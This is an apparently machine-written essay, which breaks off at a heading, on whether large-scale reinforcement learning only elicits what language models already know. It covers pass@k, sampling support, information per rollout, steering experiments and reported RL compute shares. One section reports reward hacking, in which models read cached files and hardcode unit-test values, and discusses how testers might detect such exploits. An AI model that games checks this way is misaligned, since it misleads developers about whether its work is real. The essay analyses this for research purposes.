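# Does reinforcement learning at pretraining scale still mostly elicit what a language model already knows?

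## What the elicitation view claims and why the amount of training matters

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making the higher-scoring behaviour more likely next time. Developers of large language models use it late in training, mainly to improve mathematics, programming and work with software tools. The *elicitation view* is that RL mostly increases how often a language model produces behaviours it was already capable of after pretraining, and teaches few new ones. The rival view is that enough RL can add abilities the model lacked. Much of the evidence for elicitation comes from small runs, and some developers now report using more compute for RL than for pretraining, so what held for the small runs may not hold for larger ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the question as debated, and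 Nathan Lambert puts it first on his list of open questions in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from his course on the later stages of training.

### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text in turn, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

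Midtraining comes next and keeps the same objective, but on selected data. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages, usually with more code, mathematics and instructions in the data. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) used 280 billion tokens on one NVIDIA model and 500 billion on another, and they write that frontier models now include such a stage. About a tenth of their data is recordings of AI agents calling tools, testing changes and recovering from failures.

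That tenth matters a good deal here because, if a model has trained on a million agent recordings before RL begins, an RL run that "only elicits" agent behaviour is eliciting something the model learned fairly recently, in midtraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes preparation for RL as the whole purpose of midtraining. It recounts a case in which one RL recipe produced strong gains on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, but failed entirely on Meta's Llama, which lacked the reasoning-heavy midtraining. So "base model" has to mean the model just before the RL run in question, and anyone making a comparison has to state what training that model had already received.

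Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of those answers token by token. RL usually follows. The older form, RL from human feedback, scores answers with a second network trained to predict which ones people prefer. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the outcome. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and gets a reward of 1 if it answers 77. In another, it is asked for a Fibonacci function, and the program runs the function to check whether the tenth value is 55.

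### One update

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents a large RLVR run in unusual detail. Its R1-Zero model started from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning. Each update went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. A rollout is one complete attempt, reasoning included.
2. A program scored each rollout for a correct final answer and for the required format.
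3. For each rollout, the algorithm subtracted the average score of its group of 16 and divided by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm changed the weights so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage became more probable, and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

Taking correctness alone, with reward 1 or 0, the arithmetic for a group of 16 comes out as follows.

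| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training strongly reinforces a success that is the only one in its group, but a group with no successes provides no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a known weakness of the method.

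Two further terms keep each update small. One caps how much the training objective can gain from a change in a rollout's probability in a single update, and the other penalises distance from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty stopped measuring distance from the original model after the first replacement. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

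### What the model never samples

RL can directly reward only behaviours that appear in the model's rollouts. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) calls RL a local improvement for this reason. *MInTRL* (2026) relates this limit to the number of rollouts. With finitely many, training proceeds as though reward existed only in the region that the samples cover. That region is the model's *support*, meaning the behaviours it produces often enough to appear within a stated number of samples.

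How much this restricts RL depends on what kind of behaviour is rare. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million rollouts but passed over its questions only 1.6 times, so each question got around 26 attempts. A solution to one particular problem that the model finds once in a thousand tries would have had less than a 3% chance of appearing. A habit that shows up once in a thousand tries on *every* problem, such as going back to check a result, would have appeared more than 5,000 times even if its frequency had never risen. RL is therefore much better placed to find rare habits than rare solutions. Common practice also makes rare solutions less likely to be found. Lambert lists seven published recipes that test problems beforehand and keep those the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time, because those provide the learning signal, so the model trains mostly on problems it can already solve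 some of the time.

None of this rules out new behaviour emerging gradually. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the simplest version of the argument in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently. It solves the full problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If RL on easier tasks raises each step to 70%, the model solves the full problem 17% of the time, even though it was never rewarded for doing so. With twenty steps, a model at 30% per step would succeed about three times in a hundred billion, too rarely to find by sampling, while a model at 95% per step would succeed more than a third of the time.

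They tested this by training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 updates on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, one of them based on the Rubik's cube, and then asking for chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains correlated with the product of the single-step success rates, at between 0.69 and 0.96. This is a toy setting where every step has its own checkable exercise, which real tasks often lack. When only the finished chain earns reward, the first signal still has to come from that 0.24%.

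RL can also extend a model's behaviour gradually. Each update changes the model that generates the next batch of rollouts, so behaviour it could not reach at the start can become reachable later. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a model under RL as visiting increasingly distant regions as training continues. The distance depends on the length of training, which is the main reason to doubt that short runs can settle whether RL mostly elicits what a model already knows.

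### pass@k and sharpening

The usual test of what a base model could already do is to let it try many times. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. A model that solves it 0.1% of the time needs 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. Researchers average pass@k over the problems in a benchmark.

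Whether RL counts as creating a capability can depend on the choice of $k$. Wang, Li and colleagues treat a model as incapable of a problem when its success rate is below about 2.3%, the upper bound implied by zero successes in 128 attempts. In their five-step example, the untrained model's rate is 0.24%, so by their standard RL creates a new capability. But that model would have a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts, and someone who allowed that many would call the result elicitation. Some of the dispute is only about which $k$ to use. The twenty-step example doesn't depend on this choice, because no feasible $k$ would give the untrained model a realistic chance of success.

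On the elicitation view, RL does *sharpening*, which means it moves probability towards good answers the base model already gives, without adding new ones. Sharpening raises pass@k at small k and leaves it unchanged or lower at large k. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and after RL it always solves one and never solves the other, average pass@1 rises from 10% to 50% while average pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

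Zhang, Lu and colleagues also sharpened a model without training it. They used *power sampling*, which raises the probability the base model gives to each whole response to the fourth power, so that likely responses become much likelier. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling gave no consistent gain. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, power sampling added 2.4 points and RL added 13.

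This counts against a crude form of the elicitation view, but probably not against subtler forms. The sampler handled long answers badly, and the share of AIME responses with no final answer nearly doubled. More fundamentally, RL favours answers the checker accepts, and these can be well within the base model's support without being among the high-probability answers that power sampling favours. Another experiment in the same paper shows that the needed change can be small. When the base model wrote the text but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time, it recovered 90.5% of the RL gain. Only forcing it to open with "Alright" recovered 35%.

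### The two positions

The case for elicitation rests on the update rule, which can only reward what the model samples, and on experiments. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), centres on the 2025 pass@k study by Yue and colleagues, who concluded that the base model bounds what RL can achieve. The survey also covers stronger evidence from Shao and colleagues, who found that even random rewards can improve a model's mathematics considerably. A random score contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. As evidence against elicitation, the survey cites Liu and colleagues, who found strategies absent from the base model after long training with periodic resets.

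Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, argued for the rival position in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the pass@k result came from Llama and Qwen models, and he doubted that the RL compute behind it was anywhere near the compute used to train the base models. He treats training compute as a decent proxy for how much new knowledge a model takes in, and sees "nothing structurally limiting" in the algorithm that would stop RL from adding new knowledge.

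Douglas does accept some elicitation, though. In the same interview he says that the quick early gains come from drawing out backtracking and correct answer formats, and that the rest is probably ordinary learning. An elicitation theorist could agree about the early gains. The two sides disagree about the later part of a long run, where there is the least public evidence.

His proxy is open to an objection. In pretraining every token is a lesson, while a pass-or-fail check on a rollout of up to 32,768 tokens, R1-Zero's initial limit, yields at most one bit. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that a model can learn from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of RL than per hour of pretraining. If so, equal compute would not mean equal learning, and an RL run as large as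 pretraining might still add comparatively little. (A few bits about the right thing can of course be worth more than many bits about how web pages tend to continue.)

### The AlphaZero contrast

The rival view remains plausible because RL has created expertise from scratch before. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that began with random weights and the rules of the game and saw no human games. The random network had no latent chess skill for RL to elicit. After four hours of training, it played better chess than Stockfish, then a world-champion program, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and lost none. It also discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings on its own.

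AlphaZero had advantages that language models mostly lack. Douglas points out that, draws aside, one player always wins, so there is always a signal, whereas a language model has to succeed at its task sometimes before it can learn. AlphaZero also played against itself, so its opponent was never far too strong or far too weak. Its network learned to imitate a tree search that looked ahead from each position, rather than simply reinforcing its own moves, which gave it a better target than its own first guess. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game.

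AlphaZero is a counterexample to the idea that learning from reward is *inherently* limited to elicitation, but RLVR on a language model may not resemble it. Pretraining gives the language model a far better start than random weights, enough to earn some reward from the beginning, but also concentrates its attempts on familiar approaches.

### Why exploits raise the stakes

An *exploit*, or reward hack, is a behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the task or its checker instead of by doing the task as intended. In Douglas's programming example, models find the expected values of a unit test, sometimes by reading cached files, and write those values straight into the code. The update rule does not distinguish such a rollout from an honest success.

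If RL only elicits behaviors the base model already has, then the base model produces, at some frequency, every exploit it will learn in training, and a developer could in principle find each one beforehand by sampling enough. But some exploits will have no precursor in the base model if RL also creates new behaviors.

Even in the first case, there is a large gap between what testers could find in principle and what they are likely to find in practice. Suppose the base model produces an exploit once in ten million attempts. A tester who draws 10,000 samples has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. A run the size of R1-Zero's has about a 40% chance of sampling it at least once, and a run a hundred times larger would sample it about 50 times, even without any reward making it more common. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to close this gap by fine-tuning a copy of a model on exploits and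 using the copy's reasoning to steer the original towards them. It then corrected its estimate of the exploit rates for the steering. Early in training, the method still underestimated the true rates by orders of magnitude.

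## Stating the claim so that more compute could refute it

"RL mostly elicits" can mean at least four things, and the same experiment can support one and count against another. A larger run could refute only some of them, which matters a lot for a forecast.

| Version | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | After RL, the model does nothing outside the base model's support | The RL model regularly does something the base model never does in a stated, generous number of samples |
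| Selection | Pretraining did most of the work of making good behaviour likely | On some task, RL multiplies the chance of success by more than all earlier training did |
| Mechanism | RL reuses internal machinery the base model already has | The RL model depends on machinery with no counterpart in the base |
| Ceiling | Gains from RL stop at a level the base model fixes | More RL on the same base takes performance past that level |

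### Support needs a number of samples

No result could refute the support version of the claim if it is taken literally. A language model gives every possible next token some positive probability, so it also gives a positive probability to every finite text its generation rules allow, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out. Support therefore only means something relative to a stated number of samples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) also ties support to a finite budget. It says that training elicits if it reweights behaviours within the support and creates if it changes the support. A higher score alone doesn't show which happened.

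The mathematics of RL leads to the same point. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. If $p_0(y)$ is the reference model's probability of response $y$ and $R(y)$ is its reward, the ideal trade-off between reward and penalty is

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, success becomes more likely than failure once $1/\beta$ exceeds the natural logarithm of the odds against success. For a behaviour with probability $10^{-20}$, that logarithm is 46, so any $\beta$ below about 0.022 is enough. In theory, then, reweighting alone can turn a one-in-$10^{20}$ behaviour into the usual one, but actual training still has to sample the behaviour first.

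Wu and colleagues drew up to 8,192 responses per mathematics question. If a base model fails all 8,192 times, that rules out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 0.04%. A question can also look newly solved by chance. Suppose the base model and the trained model each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average. Each has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in the test, so there is a 23% chance that only the trained model does and the question counts as newly solved, even though nothing has changed. To refute the support version, someone would need to draw a second, larger batch of base samples on the questions that look new.

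The claim is too easy to refute if the base model is sampled only a few times. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems for 200 updates, without supervised fine-tuning, and then used a language model to group solutions by strategy. Across 240 questions, 12.7% of the RL model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, 11 of the RL model's 16 responses used binary search, and none of the base model's did.

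A strategy the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time, so its absence from those samples doesn't show that RL created it. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that changing how often a system picks each of its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k at a given k. Their RL model's rise in pass@1024 from 34% to 51% on the planning task BoxNet could therefore have happened without any new strategy.

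### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. It completes the task with probability $0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$. After RL, it gets each step right 95% of the time and completes the task with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Is completing the task a new behaviour?

One answer is yes, because nobody could have obtained the behaviour by sampling. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a single success from the base model would take around $10^{24}$ tokens, more than a hundred billion times the text that Olmo 3 was pretrained on. Li and Liu call cases like this "barrier-crossing discovery", where success lies behind a series of unlikely intermediate states, and they classify it as creation. They add that reward alone doesn't get a model through those states, and that something else, such as a search procedure or credit for correct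 steps, has to preserve the intermediate progress.

The other answer is no. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, considered nearly this case in July 2026 and thought that raising the success rate on a step from 10% to 95% couldn't reasonably be called finding a solution path absent from the base model. Each correct step was already easy to observe in the base model's output. Someone who could recognise a correct step and restart from it would get the base model through the whole task in about 200 attempts, ten for each of the 20 steps.

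So the base model needs either $10^{20}$ attempts or 200, depending on whether the tester may save partial progress. Both numbers are valid, and a careful claim should give both. The whole-task number shows what a user could have got out of the model. The step-by-step number is more useful for predicting what RL can produce, because it shows whether the base model produces any correct steps for training to reinforce.

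Looking at individual steps also reveals a case that the whole-task success rate hides. A rate of $10^{-20}$ could come from nineteen steps at 95% and one step that the base model essentially never takes. Practice on easier tasks would not gradually raise the success rate on that step, because there would be no successes to reinforce. If an RL model learned the step anyway, the behaviour would be new by either measure, and this would be about the clearest possible refutation of the support version. However, any step can be divided into smaller ones, down to single tokens to which the base model gives ordinary probabilities, so a tester has to fix the size of a step before looking at the results.

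The assumption that one wrong step ruins the answer is also too strict for many tasks. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse an idealised model that sometimes recovers from mistakes. If the base model in the example had a 50% chance of recovering from each wrong step, its success rate would be $(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5)^{20}$, or about six in a million, and a large run would produce many successes.

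They prove that the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when each correct step raises the chance of final success by at least a fixed factor. The number can instead grow exponentially for a task like learning which bits of a string determine its parity, where one correct choice helps only if all the others are correct too. But their proof counts only updates on successful rollouts and leaves out the failures before each success. The strict 20-step chain takes $10^{20}$ rollouts to reach its first update.

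### Bits of selection

Byrnes's main argument in July 2026 supported the selection version. He measured each stage of training by how much it multiplies the chance of success, expressed in bits, where one bit is a doubling. In his invented example, random output succeeds at a rate of $10^{-100}$, and imitation learning (pretraining plus supervised fine-tuning) raises that to 0.1%, a gain of 322 bits. RL then raises it to 90%, a factor of 900, or about 10 bits, which is about 3% of the total gain in bits.

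He cautioned that the numbers are made up and rely on the pass@k study by Yue and colleagues, which he didn't think anyone should take at face value because it used older open models and not the best current methods. He also said that the last 10 bits matter a great deal in practice, since they separate a system that almost never works from one that nearly always does. He anticipated the objection that the base model's success rate may be far below 0.1% on long tasks, such as those in the ProRL experiment, and replied that random output would do far worse on those tasks too.

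The 20-step example can test this reply. Suppose that each step requires one particular token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Random output gets a step right with probability $10^{-5}$ and the whole task with probability $10^{-100}$. Earlier training raises the probability for the whole task to $10^{-20}$, a gain of 266 bits, and RL raises it to 36%, a gain of another 65 bits. RL's share of the total gain is 20%, up from 3%. But if each step requires ten particular tokens, the share drops to 2%.

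The result depends mostly on how unlikely a given text is to be produced at random. That probability is so low that the selection version is close to true by construction for anything written in language. In the one-token case, RL would contribute more than half of the bits only if it raised each step from a probability below about 0.3%. AlphaZero met the equivalent standard, since all of its selection came from training on its own games. For language models, I wouldn't be surprised if no amount of extra compute enabled RL to meet it. The selection version is best read as a description of where a model's abilities came from, and it puts little limit on what RL can add.

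Several commenters on Byrnes's argument replied that a few bits of information can matter most. One agreed that nearly all the information in a model comes from pretraining, but noted that much of it is facts about things like cities and pastries. Goals and general methods of reasoning may take very little information to specify, just as a working RL training program fits in about 500 lines of code. Another commenter asked why companies would spend a fifth of their compute (a guess) on RL if it contributed so little. A company allocating compute sensibly would shift it between RL and pretraining until an extra unit was equally useful in either.

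Byrnes answered that RL makes a small change to the model that greatly improves the things companies care about. He also changed a heading from saying that RL contributes less to *capabilities* to saying that an hour of RL conveys less *information* than an hour of imitation learning. That seems to me a significant concession, because the dispute is about capabilities.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) applied RL to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had supervised fine-tuning, and let training change only 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes (208 bits). The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and came within 5% of what full fine-tuning achieved. Supervised fine-tuning did not work with so small an update. Since 208 bits can hardly contain a method for solving word problems, the update must have redirected something the model already had. This is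 good evidence for elicitation, at least on easy mathematics, and equally good evidence against judging RL's importance by the number of bits.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) give a more principled count for supervised fine-tuning. They add up a model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract the loss the finished model would have on the same number of fresh examples. The difference, in bits, estimates how much generalisable structure training put into the weights. They developed this measure because accuracy and loss curves can't separate eliciting from teaching, since a model can start with a score of zero whether an ability is hidden or missing.

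The measure doesn't apply directly to RL because RL has no labelled answers to sum over. One could fine-tune the base model on the RL model's answers and count the bits it needs to match the RL model, but that would measure how hard the behaviour is to copy, which may be quite different from how hard it was to find.

### One bit per rollout

Toby Ord, in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Dwarkesh Patel both consider how much information RL training could deliver at most. A pass-or-fail rollout provides at most one bit. Ord puts the maximum for each pretraining token at about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token out of a vocabulary. He estimates that the typical figure for most of pretraining is about 3 bits, because a good model can already partly predict the next token. Here is the comparison for 100,000 tokens.

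| Use of 100,000 tokens | Information available |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, upper limit | 1,600,000 bits |
| Pretraining, most of the run | about 300,000 bits |
| One RL rollout, model passes 50% of the time | 1 bit |
| One RL rollout, model passes 1% of the time | 0.08 bits |

The last row reflects Patel's addition. A pass-or-fail check is most informative when both outcomes are equally likely, and an expected failure provides very little information. Showing the model a correct answer, by contrast, is most informative when the model gave that answer a low probability. If that probability is 0.1%, seeing the answer provides about 10 bits, while checking the model's own attempt provides about 0.01 bits on average. Patel concluded that we should expect elicitation, because a base model that rarely passes gives RL almost nothing to learn from. This reasoning also supports the common practice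 of keeping only problems with pass rates between 20% and 80%, where each rollout yields at least 0.72 bits on average.

Over a full run, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could have provided at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or 0.66 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens come to about 2.2 terabytes, more than three million times as much.

Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. A model may use one source of information better than another, a graded score could carry more than one bit, and a lot of the information in pretraining data is useless, like the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He accepts that RL can teach a narrow task in great depth, but he hypothesizes that the shortage of information will limit breadth, so models will gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that earlier models picked up from pretraining.

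### Few bits about the right thing

In a reply also from July 2026, Beren Millidge argues that information per token can't fully explain how well a training method works. If it did, RL on language models should be hopeless, yet RL often produces strong gains within ten updates. Millidge also says that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though it has a signal on every token.

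Millidge suggests that pretraining bits and RL bits concern different objectives. Pretraining bits are about predicting the next token, and most next tokens have little to do with whether a task succeeds, so only a small part of that information concerns success. RL bits are only about success. RL can therefore move the model's weights a short distance but very precisely in the useful direction, and that small change in weights may still change behaviour a lot. This works only because pretraining has already brought the model close to where it needs to be, so RL couldn't teach a model English this way. On Millidge's account, midtraining helps with harder tasks because it shortens the distance RL has to cover.

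Millidge labels all this as speculative. I find it convincing as an answer to anyone who infers small effects from few bits. It weakens the elicitation view less than one might expect, because Millidge agrees that RL ends up near where it started. The phrase "about success" is also slightly generous, since the bit only records whether the output passed the check, and Millidge explicitly assumes that the check measures the right thing. The bit also doesn't show which of the model's 100,000 tokens earned the reward, so training needs many rollouts to average out the noise.

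### Looking for old machinery in the new model

If RL changes a model only slightly, the trained model should mostly reuse what the base model already had, which researchers can check inside the network. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrids in which the base model generated the text and the trained model determined when to steer it towards a kind of reasoning, such as checking a result. They steered it by adding a direction, called a *steering vector*, to the base model's internal activity. With four models trained by RL alone, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. With four models trained by supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, they recovered 11%. Random vectors made the hybrids worse than the base model,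 so the gains depended on the particular directions used.

The average hides a shortfall that grew with model size. On the MATH500 benchmark, the hybrids scored below the RL models by 0.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3 points at 1.5 billion, 12 points at 7 billion and 14 points at 32 billion. The shortfall might reflect new mechanisms, or skilled use of existing ones that a handful of vectors can't imitate. Recovery was only about 20% for QwQ-32B, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then RL, but this is weak evidence about RL because the comparison used the model from before the fine-tuning.

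*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) is consistent with the main result. It compared circuits of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and found that RL preserved a broader set of the base model's heads than supervised fine-tuning did. The circuits had about 295 heads with RL and 265 with supervised fine-tuning, a fairly modest difference.

A failed attempt at steering is weak evidence of new mechanisms, because the steering method may be too crude. To refute the mechanism version of the claim, I would want to see recovery fall steadily as one base model receives more RL, with the steering method held fixed.

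### A ceiling that more training doesn't lift

Barzilai and colleagues give a small example in which the base model sets a ceiling. The prompt is a 1 or a 2, each half the time, and the model must write two digits after it. Writing 1, 1 always passes the check, while writing 2, 2 passes only when the prompt was 1. Let $p$ be the chance that the model writes a 1 at each position. If it starts with a 1, it passes with probability $p$, and if it starts with a 2, it passes with probability $(1-p)/2$. The two probabilities are equal at $p = 1/3$. If $p$ starts above $1/3$, training pushes the model towards always writing 1 and a perfect score. If $p$ starts below $1/3$, training pushes it towards always writing 2, and the score settles at 50% however long training continues.

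A base model with $p = 0.2$ finds the perfect answer in 4% of attempts. When the prompt is 2, its pass@100 is 98% before RL and zero after. The ceiling here is well below what the base model could already do, so the ceiling version of the claim can be true for reasons unrelated to support. A plateau in a real run could also come from the recipe. Attributing it to the base model would require showing that different recipes on the same base level off at about the same place, and that the same recipe levels off elsewhere on a different base.

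### What a hundredfold increase would change

If a run of R1-Zero's size had 100 times the compute and used it all for more rollouts of the same length, it would sample behaviours 100 times rarer, a gain of 6.6 bits. The strict 20-step chain would still have only $5 \times 10^{-12}$ expected successes. If the compute went into rollouts 100 times longer instead, the number of checks and the limit on information would stay the same, although longer attempts may succeed more often.

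The limit on information rises from 0.66 to 66 megabytes in the first case. That is still tiny compared with pretraining, which suggests that even a much larger run of this kind won't teach as broad a body of knowledge. Ord's prediction about breadth also has some early support from Cheng and colleagues, who trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems and found that their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. But the limit doesn't settle whether RL can teach a new *skill*, because if 208 bits can transform a model's performance on word problems, 530 million bits may be enough to teach one.

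Bits of selection are no more helpful here, because they can barely change even when the model becomes able to handle much longer tasks. A task that the model already completes 90% of the time has only 0.15 bits left to gain. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% adds only 0.06 bits per step, but it would let the model complete tasks five times as long about as often as before (37% of the time for 100-step tasks, against 36% for 20-step tasks).

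Millidge also doesn't say how short the short distance is. A run with a hundred times more compute might exhaust what lies near the base model and then stop improving. Or it might make many short moves in a row, each bringing the next set of tasks within reach. Results from small runs are equally consistent with both possibilities.

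## Establishing how much compute goes into reinforcement learning

Some RL runs have probably been about a hundred times the size of R1-Zero's. One measure of a run's size is its *RL compute share*, which is the compute used for RL, including rollouts, divided by the compute used to pretrain the same model. A share of 100% is called *parity*. Until about September 2024, the share was around 1% or less for most language models. By 2026, at least one developer was publishing figures that suggest a share above 100%. Many of the numbers in between are vague, second-hand or in different units.

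### What developers have reported

*How far can reasoning models scale?*, a May 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, quotes a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to reach hundreds of millions and billions.

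In April, OpenAI (2025) released its reasoning model o3 and reported having pushed RL "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute. Epoch AI found the same tenfold increase over the earlier o1 on a graph from OpenAI's livestream. The presenters didn't explain the axis, but it probably showed RL compute alone. An early version of o1 on the graph had ten thousand times less compute than o3 and still scored about 25% on AIME, which would be very surprising if the axis counted all training. Because o1's RL compute isn't public, the tenfold increase isn't enough to work out what share of o3's training compute went to RL.

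As a rough guide to o1, Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1, which had similar benchmark scores. Its colleague Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's RL involved about 2 trillion generated tokens and $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of arithmetic in which researchers count compute). That is about 20% of the pretraining of R1's base, DeepSeek-V3. The estimate looks too high for R1-Zero, at least. Its 5.3 million rollouts would come to only 350 billion tokens even if every one had run to twice the initial length limit, and by the same conversion that is 3% to 4% of pretraining. (R1 itself had a separate RL run, which this count leaves out.)

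Other open models used far less compute for RL. Epoch AI puts the RL stage of NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra at under 1% of its base model's pretraining compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning at under 0.01%. Llama-Nemotron still scored about as well as R1 and o1, so a good score is poor evidence of a large RL run. NVIDIA and Microsoft had first done supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models already trained with RL.

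In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on RL as generally small compared with spending on pretraining. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times more compute than before. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) interpreted this as equal spending on RL and pretraining, which it called an industry first. xAI's announcement doesn't give the ratio of RL to pretraining, and "pretraining scale" could also refer to the number of chips used.

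Sources also differ on what the tenfold figure compares. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* compares Grok 4's RL compute with Grok 3's. R&D World reported that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba compared Grok 4's RL with that of any rival model, while Elon Musk claimed a tenfold rise in training as a whole. If Musk meant total compute, and RL used as much of it as pretraining, then Grok 4's pretraining alone must have taken five times as much compute as all of Grok 3's training. A simpler reading is that only RL grew tenfold.

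DeepSeek gave its next, more modest figure in December, when *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the budget for post-training at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Post-training includes everything after pretraining, not only RL.

The highest figures come from Cursor, which makes a programming editor and trains its own models for it. Cursor released Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026 (TestingCatalog, *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks*, 2026). According to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) adds that post-training compute exceeded pretraining compute. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL compute was at least about 5% of its pretraining compute. This case is unusually useful for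 the elicitation question because the base model stayed fixed while RL grew.

Composer 2 followed in March, built on a different base, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, described Cursor's part as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL (a 4x scale-up)". The "4x" could mean that the final model took four times as much compute as its base, in which case Cursor contributed 75% of the total. It could also mean that Composer 2 received four times as much RL compute as Composer 1.5, in which case Cursor's share can't be calculated from this figure.

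Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, again building on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL", which leaves 15% for Moonshot's training.

Cursor's 85% can be roughly converted into FLOP. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens on top of an earlier model, Kimi K2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token. At 6 FLOP per active weight per token, that pretraining took about $2.9\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Cursor's 85% would then be at least $1.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP, and about double that if Kimi K2 took as much compute again. If only half of the lower figure was RL, that would still be nearly 80 times the upper limit for R1-Zero. The lower figure is also well below $10^{26}$ FLOP, which the largest training runs had already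 passed by May 2025, so a run of fairly ordinary size can still have a very high share.

### What a reported share includes

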